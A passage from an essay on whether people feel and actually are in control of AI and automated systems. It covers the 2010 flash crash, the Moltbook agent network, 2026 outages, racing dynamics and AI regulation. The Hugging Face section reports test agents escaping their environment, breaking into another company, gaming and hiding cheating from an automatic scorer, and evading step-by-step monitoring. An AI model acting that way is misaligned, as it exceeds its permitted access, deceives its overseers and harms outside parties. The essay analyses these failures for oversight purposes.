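For now, developers, like everyone else, would still have limited insight into why a model made a particular choice and what it worked out without writing anything down. Interpretability research has reduced this opacity since Amodei's essay, but in that time models have also learned to do more of their reasoning where nobody can yet read it.

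## Incident reports: four cases of felt and actual control

Technical tests measure what overseers could see if they looked, but not whether anyone looks in time or can act on what they find. Reports of real incidents sometimes show this, and occasionally also record what people felt. The first case is the US stock market crash of 2010, in which people lost control to programs much simpler than today's AI. The other three date from 2026: the alarm over a social network for AI agents, a break-in by agents that OpenAI was testing, and a run of technology failures that many people suspected AI of causing.

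### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The fall began in the market for E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe, and offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from about $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. Then a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion.

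The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary in a trade publication, gives most of the timeline.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
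| **2:32 p.m.** | The fund's program starts selling |
| **2:41–2:44** | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them, and the price falls about 3% |
| **2:45:13–2:45:27** | High-frequency traders pass contracts rapidly among themselves, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| **2:45:28** | An automatic rule stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| **2:45:33** | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
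| **2:45–3:00** | Buyers disappear for some individual shares |
| **2:51** | The fund's program stops selling |
| **3:08** | E-minis are nearly back to their price before the plunge |

Each minute, the fund's program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If trading doubled, so did the program's target. But trading can be heavy even when few buyers want to keep what they buy. In the 15 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund had earlier spread a sale of similar size over five hours and done part of it by hand.

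In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. They identified 16 high-frequency traders among more than 15,000 accounts. They compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in the price, and found that the relationship did not differ significantly while prices were plunging. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. During the fall, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, far more than the high-frequency traders were willing to hold.

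In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. Their data contain only completed trades, so they could not see withdrawn offers. Still, the fastest programs seem to have been doing what they did every day. Someone monitoring each one for unusual behaviour might have found nothing wrong, as with the two booksellers' pricing programs. Chilton, one of the commissioners, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

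Traders could see prices falling but not why. Some firms' systems shut down automatically, and people then had to work out whether the prices were errors and whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades. Because so many kinds of security fell together, several traders feared a "cataclysmic event" they had not yet heard about. The official explanation did not reassure the journalist Kevin Drum (2010), who found it "kinda scary" that "this stuff isn't even happening at human speeds anymore."

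Drum was right about the speed. In testimony to the US Senate on behalf of the exchange, Duffy (2010) said the price dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second just before trading paused. The participants in Kasahara and colleagues' experiment needed about half that time just to tap a target. But the exchange already had a rule that stopped trading for five seconds if automatic sell orders were about to push the price more than six points out of range. During the pause, people and programs could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. An auction then set a new starting price.

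Nobody could have worked out what was wrong in five seconds, and the rule didn't require anyone to. The price also could not fall further while trading was stopped, which avoided the problem of correcting a fast process too late. In effect, the people who had written the rule beforehand controlled the market at 2:45.

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with bringing about the recovery by letting buyers return. CME had an interest in that conclusion, but the regulators' staff also judged that pausing a market can give people time to think and programs time to reset. It's impossible to tell from one crash what would have happened without the pause, since the sellers might have been about to run out. The market was also still fragile afterwards. FIA, a futures industry association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far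 fewer orders were waiting than before.

The pause also covered only E-minis. Over the next quarter of an hour, some shares traded for as little as a penny and others for as much as $100,000. Many firms had automatic stops that protected them individually, but when many firms withdrew at once, hardly anyone was left to buy. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40. Distribution therefore mattered as well as speed, because the firms' separate stops did not provide a safe way to stop the whole market.

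In 2010, a rule for halting the entire stock market already existed, but it required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index and was not triggered that day. The threshold is now a 7% fall in the S&P 500. The current rule halted trading four times in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), and the SEC made it permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022).

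Individual shares have had their own safeguards since June 2010. At first, trading in a share paused for five minutes if its price had moved 10% within five minutes. Since 2013, exchanges have instead blocked trades outside a set range around the share's recent average price, and they pause trading if the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds. After this system caused repeated pauses on 24 August 2015, the exchanges changed how trading restarts. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the limits permanent. It cited an analysis in which some methods showed that the limits reduced extreme, short-lived price swings more than the earlier pauses had.

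### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, posted manifestos against humanity and seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which some people expect AI to start improving beyond human understanding. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, called it one of the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

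These remarks express amazement as much as fear, and nobody seems to have surveyed readers about how much control they felt. But the story that spread was about machines organising themselves with no one in charge. People readily attribute minds to machines they find unpredictable, and these machines also wrote about having minds.

Doubts grew when the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that only 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, about 88 each, and that people could pose as agents to post. Wiz's Gal Nagli, quoted by Fortune (2026), concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

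The count of owners doesn't show who decided what the agents posted. Someone with 88 agents might dictate every post, or might switch them all on and never look again. Li tried to separate these possibilities by timing. The software behind most Moltbook agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person who tells an agent to post immediately breaks the rhythm. Li measured how irregular each account was with the coefficient of variation:

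CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An account that posts after gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours has a CoV of about 0.2. One that posts after gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of about 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were in between. About 46,000 other accounts had posted too little to classify.

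The timing of posts is an imperfect sign of whether an agent or its owner is in charge. An agent can post on schedule while following its owner's script word for word, and an unreliable computer can make an independent agent post at irregular times. Four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments, almost all of them on 5 February and often within seconds of each other on the same post. Li concludes that a single person ran all four, which would make that person the source of the machine-like timing, but the comments were varied enough to cast some doubt on this conclusion.

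Li mainly checks the method against a 44-hour shutdown after the security flaw became known, but gives two explanations of the restart that can't both be right. In one passage, Li says human-run accounts came back first because autonomous agents had to wait for their owners to log them in again, and 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing. In another, Li says autonomous agents came back first because they didn't need to be set up again, and their share of active accounts rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. Both figures could be correct, since they cover different periods. An account's timing was also unrelated to its content and to who owned it, so the 54.8% is best treated as a rough estimate.

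Li also traced six viral stories and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only four of the originating accounts could be classified by timing, and a random sample of four classified accounts would include no autonomous ones about half the time. Two other details are more helpful. Moltbook's own instructions to agents suggested the phrase "my human", which many readers had found eerie. Hostility to humanity was also rare, appearing in 0.43% of posts before the shutdown and 0.06% after it.

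Other researchers describe a kind of control between dictating posts and having no say. *When Agents Talk* explains that owners write files setting out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some owners leave much more to the agent than others. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), users described choosing the material, the direction and the limits but not the individual posts. Some wanted the agents to produce something they had never thought of, and achieved this by giving up control of the details. The interviews can't show how common this was. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not verify that all the accounts it studied were non-human, which is a problem for any study that treats posts on Moltbook as the behaviour of AI.

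Owners could rewrite their agents' instructions or switch them off, and the site's operators could take it offline, as they did in February. But owners had less control than they probably thought. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that anyone with one of the exposed access keys could act as another owner's agent, delete its posts or give it malicious instructions. The opacity that mattered was therefore mostly uncertainty about who was behind each account, which better identity checks could have reduced. Distribution made the alarm worse, because 88 agents with one owner look like many separate participants.

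### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Avcioglu (2026) dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. OpenAI was measuring the agents' cybersecurity skills and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

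Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). By its own account, OpenAI first received an alert about suspicious activity on 19 July, found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

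No news account describes how OpenAI's staff felt during that week. But on 17 July the company acted as if it might be a victim of the attack, so it evidently didn't know it had lost control of its own test. The alert came eight days after the intrusion began and six days after it ended. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agents at any time if it had known what they were doing. Wiener had warned of this problem in 1960.

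The agents wrote down their reasoning at the time, so METR could later learn why they had joined the attack without looking inside a neural network. But there was a lot to read, and no alarm showed where to look. At ten seconds per message, one person would have needed about 194 hours to read the message board. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Stephen Casper of Harvard is surprised that OpenAI had only recently started to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step alone. A plan spread over many steps and agents can be hard to spot if a monitor sees only one piece at a time.

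Distribution and unread records therefore seem to have mattered more than speed. The agents worked quickly, but the intrusion lasted three days, and anyone who learned of it on the first day would have had time to respond. OpenAI has since added closer monitoring and stricter isolation for its tests.

Headlines called the agents "rogue", and experts disagreed about the word. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said "It's not gone rogue" and argued that the agent had been given a task and had cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant the model had developed malicious goals of its own. He also rejected the idea that the agent had simply done as it was told, since breaking into another company was clearly not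 an acceptable way to do the task.

Woodward and Hobbhahn disagree less about what happened than about what to call it. Woodward's account fits the agents' pursuit of their test scores, and Hobbhahn's fits their attempts to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer. By Chin and colleagues' definition, OpenAI lost control whichever term is right, because the agents' sub-goals no longer served its main goal. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' abilities safely, but they cheated to get answers and broke into another company's systems.

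The known damage was limited. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and OpenAI later reported that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. Both companies were in a good position to investigate, and Hobbhahn thought it lucky that the agents had not harmed ordinary people instead.

### The outages of November 2026

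Seven large organisations had technology failures within a week in November 2026. The dates come from KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, a version of an Associated Press story, and some of the causes come from TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026).

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| **11 November** | Microsoft | Email and other workplace services | A server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
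| **13 November** | Federal Aviation Administration | A communications network, which halted departures nationwide for over four hours | Overloaded old equipment |
| **16 November** | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug |
| **16 November** | United Airlines | Systems needed for departures | None reported |
| **17 November** | Apple | The App Store and other services | An internal update |
| **17 November** | Marriott | Signing in to its website and app | A "technical issue" |
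| **17 November** | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Maintenance and security repairs |

The timing led people to look for a single explanation, and conspiracy theories spread on social media. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an earlier version of the Associated Press story, quotes Jake Smith, who makes videos about politics. He said the failures had made people realise how much of their lives depended on systems they didn't fully understand, and had given them "a sense of helplessness".

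The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that anyone had caused them deliberately, and Microsoft said that AI and AI agents had not caused its failure. These statements came from the organisations whose systems had failed, most of which gave few details. But they named different, mostly ordinary causes, and no evidence has emerged that AI directly caused the outages.

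TechRadar cites an estimate that this was the worst run of outages in 13 years, which makes coincidence seem unlikely, but how unlikely depends on how often such outages normally happen. If large organisations had two independent outages a week on average, seven or more would fall in the same week by chance about once every four years. With an average of one a week, it would happen about once every 230 years. There is no agreed count of such outages, and journalists probably report more of them once they are looking for a pattern. Marriott's sign-in trouble might have gone unnoticed in a quieter week.

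AI does seem to have played an indirect part. HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*, which reproduces much of the Associated Press's reporting, explains that AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Organisations rushed to repair their systems before hackers could exploit the flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems, including some at the NSA, had not come back up as expected after these repairs.

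If Clayton is right, AI affected the NSA's network by finding flaws faster than people could safely fix them. That is a problem of speed, though people still chose when to make the repairs and how much to test them first. Distribution mattered more to the public. Findlay Whitelaw of the security company Exabeam told TechRadar that many services rely on a handful of shared platforms, so a fault in one can affect many people at once. The hidden connections and lack of slack fit Perrow's account.

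The engineers at each organisation were best placed to intervene, because they could trace the fault and restart the system. Travellers and bank customers could do little except wait, so their sense of helplessness was accurate, even if they were wrong to blame AI for it.

### Whose control, and when

The same incident can belong in several cells of the table of felt and actual control, because people differ in what they know and what they can do.

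| | Had control | Lacked control |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt in control** | Moltbook users who set their agents' direction and limits, while nobody else was using their keys | OpenAI's staff from 11 July until the alert on 19 July |
| **Did not feel in control** | A public alarmed by Moltbook, whose operators could and did take it offline | Traders during the worst of the 2010 crash, and travellers during the November outages |

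Two of these placements are debatable. OpenAI's felt control is inferred from its actions. The alarmed public had control only in the sense that somebody could act on its behalf, since a person reading about Crustafarianism at home could not reprogram an agent or close the site. The traders would belong in a different cell if the question were whether society controlled the market, because the exchange's rule worked while the traders were still trying to understand what was happening.

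Journalists and researchers wrote about all four incidents because they were striking. Nobody reports that an agent stayed inside its test environment, and a loss of control that no one notices can't be reported. Because of this selection, the four cases can show that people sometimes lose control without feeling it, and sometimes feel helpless when somebody could step in, but not how often either happens or which is more common.

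Early accounts can also be wrong. In July, Stokel-Walker reported that OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face to get the hidden answers to the test. By late August, METR and Redwood Research had found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. To judge whether its staff should have acted on them, an investigator would need to know how many similar signals had come from harmless tests. Missing the real warnings was a serious failure if there had been only a few false ones, but if there had been thousands, staff would have needed a better way to sort them. Simply telling staff to pay more attention would then have repeated the mistake that Bainbridge described in 1983.

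## The historical and institutional record: who can steer AI development

Better alarms might have helped OpenAI's staff notice sooner that their agents had left the test, but they would not address the feeling of the actor in Germany who told Beacock and colleagues that AI was "just going to happen". That feeling is more about companies and governments than machines. People choose to train each new model, and it can seem that nobody can make them choose otherwise.

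A company or government may keep developing AI because it can't change course or because it doesn't want to. These cases are hard to tell apart from outside, since new models appear either way, but the first calls for new tools or agreements and the second for a reason to stop.

### The idea that technology escapes its makers

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul stated this idea most starkly in *The Technological Society* (1954). By "technique" Ellul meant any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, whether it involves a machine or a way of running an office or an election campaign. Ellul argued that once people can measure which of two methods works better, they hardly choose any more, because anyone who keeps the worse method falls behind. Each new method also creates problems that seem to need further technique, as cars created a need for traffic engineers. Ellul thought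 this process would continue by itself unless people resisted, and hoped the book would alert them to it.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined such arguments in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and accepted only part of them. In Winner's account, people adopt a technology, rebuild their work and laws around it, and then treat the result as fixed. They even change their goals to suit their tools, which Winner called "reverse adaptation". An engineer who starts taking on only the projects that coding agents do well has done this. In Winner's similar reading of *Frankenstein*, the inventor's great mistake is to run away from the creature instead of taking responsibility for it. In a later essay, Winner called the general habit "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. If people lost some of their control because they stopped noticing their choices, they can recover part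 of it by reexamining those choices.

Many historians and sociologists reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. In the 1980s, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the early bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was daring, while many others thought it dangerous. Makers tried many designs, and the lower "safety" bicycle became standard only as riders and makers came to agree on what a bicycle was for. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička (2026) discusses in *Why do we need social singularity?*, compares a new technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects determinism about AI. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, and think people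 and organisations can stay in control throughout.

People shaped what the bicycle became, but its history doesn't show that anyone could have prevented it. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that determinism can be partly right on a large scale. A single firm or country may choose freely among technologies, but if it chooses a weaker one, its economic or military rivals may overtake it. Over decades, the survivors will mostly be those that chose more powerful technologies, so competition has the effect that Ellul attributed to technique.

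### Why companies race when they would rather slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two parties who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for that company.

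| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed.

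A law can change the payoffs directly. If it penalizes racing by more than 1, slowing becomes the better choice whatever the other company does.

Verification helps if a company can respond to what it learns. Suppose the table describes each month of a one-year agreement, and a company that catches its rival racing will race from then on. Compared with what it would get if both kept slowing, a company that cheats from the start gains 1 each month until its rival notices, then loses 2 each month afterwards. It comes out ahead only if it hides its cheating for more than eight months. But a company that waits until the last month to cheat escapes punishment, which is a serious weakness if the winner of the race would gain a lasting lead.

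Having few companies also helps, because each must trust all the others. If each company independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that they all do is 81% with two companies, about 53% with six and about 12% with 20.

The companies may not value the outcomes this way. A company that feared an uncontrolled race might rate racing alone at 2 instead of 4, and so prefer a joint slowdown to winning. It should then slow down whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. To get such companies to slow down, reassuring them about their rivals would matter more than punishing them for racing.

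### Losing influence without a takeover

Competition could also weaken people's control even if every AI system obeyed its owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues for this in six steps.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems need human work. A state that lives on workers' taxes has a reason to look after workers.
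3. If AI does the work, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The damage spreads. Companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence the laws and opinions that might have restrained them.
6. People may eventually be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

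The economy is their clearest example. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do others, but AI may compete with people at almost all mental work. A company that insists on close human oversight could then lose to one that doesn't, and households would lose the wages that let them influence what companies produce. In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on investments or state payments while their share of economic decisions shrinks. They might lose control while feeling almost as much in control as before.

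Jedlička objects that in this account, changes reinforce one another and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed their course. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken resistance and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their argument explains how opposition could fail but doesn't establish that it will.

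The claim that people lose political influence when they stop working is also doubtful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments compete for their votes. A defender of the argument could answer that the state still needs younger workers, who expect to become pensioners themselves. States funded by oil are a closer comparison, because they need less tax from their citizens, and many of them are undemocratic. Norway, however, was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that the danger described in the second step is real, but that strong institutions can resist it if people build them early enough. How long people have to do so depends on how fast AI replaces them, and this is the point on which Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most with Kulveit and colleagues.

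### What the companies did in 2026

By September, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes signatory Leo Gao of OpenAI: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

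The word "willing" is accurate because a company can stop alone, at least briefly. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a company can't stop its rivals, so the letter is evidence that no company can steer the whole field, and that each is unwilling to accept the disadvantage of slowing first.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, which would provide the verification any agreement needs. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but noted that some forms of coordination raise legal problems and would need government support. Competition law can forbid rivals from jointly restricting what they produce.

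David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied "go ahead", arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and need nobody's permission to slow down (reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). Demanding their preferred rules first, he wrote, would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, argues that large companies can easily absorb the cost of audits but start-ups cannot.

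Sacks is right that each company can slow its own work. But two companies can't set the field's pace if others are close behind, and in October Artificial Analysis ranked a Google model first (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*). The charge of regulatory capture concerns the companies' motives, but a rule that suits them could still reduce the danger. Amodei's proposals would cover only the most advanced developers, so most start-ups would not pay for the audits unless they caught up.

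In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess risks before training or using a new frontier model, submit to outside tests, and accept embedded evaluators. Regulators could block models whose safeguards were no longer adequate for their abilities. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

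The waiting period would matter more as AI research sped up. If each generation took 300 days to build, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 20%. If AI cut the build time to 30 days, the same wait could triple the cycle's length. People would have time to study each model before it affected the next, so the limit would work without anyone having to react quickly. The wait could slow research by less than this, since researchers could keep working with older models.

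Anthropic has also taken some steps alone. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. These steps are the clearest evidence that a leading company can slow down without a law or a deal. Six weeks is a modest delay, though, and Diario TI notes that Amodei calls the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. In September, Karpf had pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

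Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", meaning that nobody can choose one and that Amodei would reject it even if they could. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees on both points. Lifland thinks making AI safe will require many years of slower work, far longer than the US lead over China, and wants the US to pause and negotiate with China.

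### What governments did

The US government showed in June that it can intervene quickly, when a single letter led Anthropic to withdraw two of the world's most capable models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable and Mythos, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes the company's objection to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". According to Mondaq, a second letter two weeks later exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable.

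Ten days earlier, the same government had declined to make its reviews of new models compulsory. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that a draft had asked companies to give the government up to 90 days' access to new models before release. After lobbying by the industry and by Sacks, the final order reduced the maximum to 30 days and stated that nothing in the programme was mandatory.

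The White House accord of 29 September relies on the companies too. The heads of six companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027. Auditors could provide some verification, but the penalty for racing in the payoff table is still zero.

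The government had used compulsion in June, so the accord is evidence that it was unwilling, rather than unable, to slow AI down. A government that wants AI to advance quickly, and succeeds, is still steering its development. The many Americans who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may be right to feel that they are not steering it.

Some states have gone further. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, large frontier developers in New York must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies covered, which have revenue just over $500 million. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the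 Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws are evidence that legislatures can bind AI companies. They mainly make companies disclose what they are doing, so they may help people steer AI development later without slowing it now. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws judged "onerous". If the federal government wins in court, states that are willing to act could be unable to.

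Countries face the same dilemma as companies. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic", but Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a much smaller step than a limit on training, but it suggests that rivals can cooperate where neither gives up much.

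### Models that nobody can recall

The June order worked because people reached Fable and Mythos through Anthropic's own systems. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can download the model, run it and remove its safeguards. Developers choose whether to publish the weights, but once they do, neither they nor a government can switch off the copies. Governments could still make the largest models harder to run by putting pressure on the companies that rent out computing power.

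The same Townhall column that attacks audits puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a dangerous ability that a leading company discovers in January could appear in a downloadable model by May. Slowing the leading companies would delay this only if the developers of open models depend on them. Some do, because they train their models on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, while Anthropic says it has never advocated banning open weights.

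### Two cases of restraint

People have held back promising technologies before. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued binding rules for its grant holders.

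In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. They later agreed to stop using CFCs almost completely. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries comply. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

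| | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has to hold back** | A small research community | A few dozen producers, and governments | A few leading companies, and others months behind |
| **What they give up** | Some experiments, for a while | Products with workable substitutes | The abilities that customers pay for |
| **What would reveal cheating** | Colleagues and publications | Measurements of the air | Large data centres are visible, but what they compute is not |

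In both the July letter and Berg's, the people who understood the work best raised the alarm. But Berg's group stopped its own experiments before asking others to stop theirs, and few of its members had shareholders or customers. The companies that made CFCs could sell their customers a substitute, but AI has no such substitute, because the ability to find flaws in software makes it both useful for defence and dangerous.

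Verification is the other large difference. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere found that somebody was still producing a banned CFC. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. Atmospheric measurements can't detect a forbidden training run. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons in one respect. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and inspectors could count chips more easily than they could search every laboratory.

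### Who gains from each story

Companies that want to keep racing benefit when people believe AI's course is inevitable, because nobody can blame them for what they couldn't prevent. Their investors benefit too, as do officials who would rather not regulate. People who call AI controllable may also have an interest in being believed. Evaluators need AI systems to evaluate, and a company that claims to build AI carefully needs customers and regulators to believe that care is enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe this too, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy.

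Some people use both stories at once. Amodei presents the risks of AI as controllable and a pause as infeasible, which suits a company that wants to keep building under stricter rules. Sacks describes the companies as free to stop whenever they like, which suits a government that doesn't want to make them stop. These interests are a reason to check each claim against what companies and governments have done, though they don't show that any claim is false.

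Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who found "inevitability and helplessness" among the people who build AI too, and said that some of them wanted an outside force to stop them. This is only one observer's impression, but believing that an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, two AI companies might both prefer to slow down together, but if each thinks the other will probably race, each has good reason to race too.
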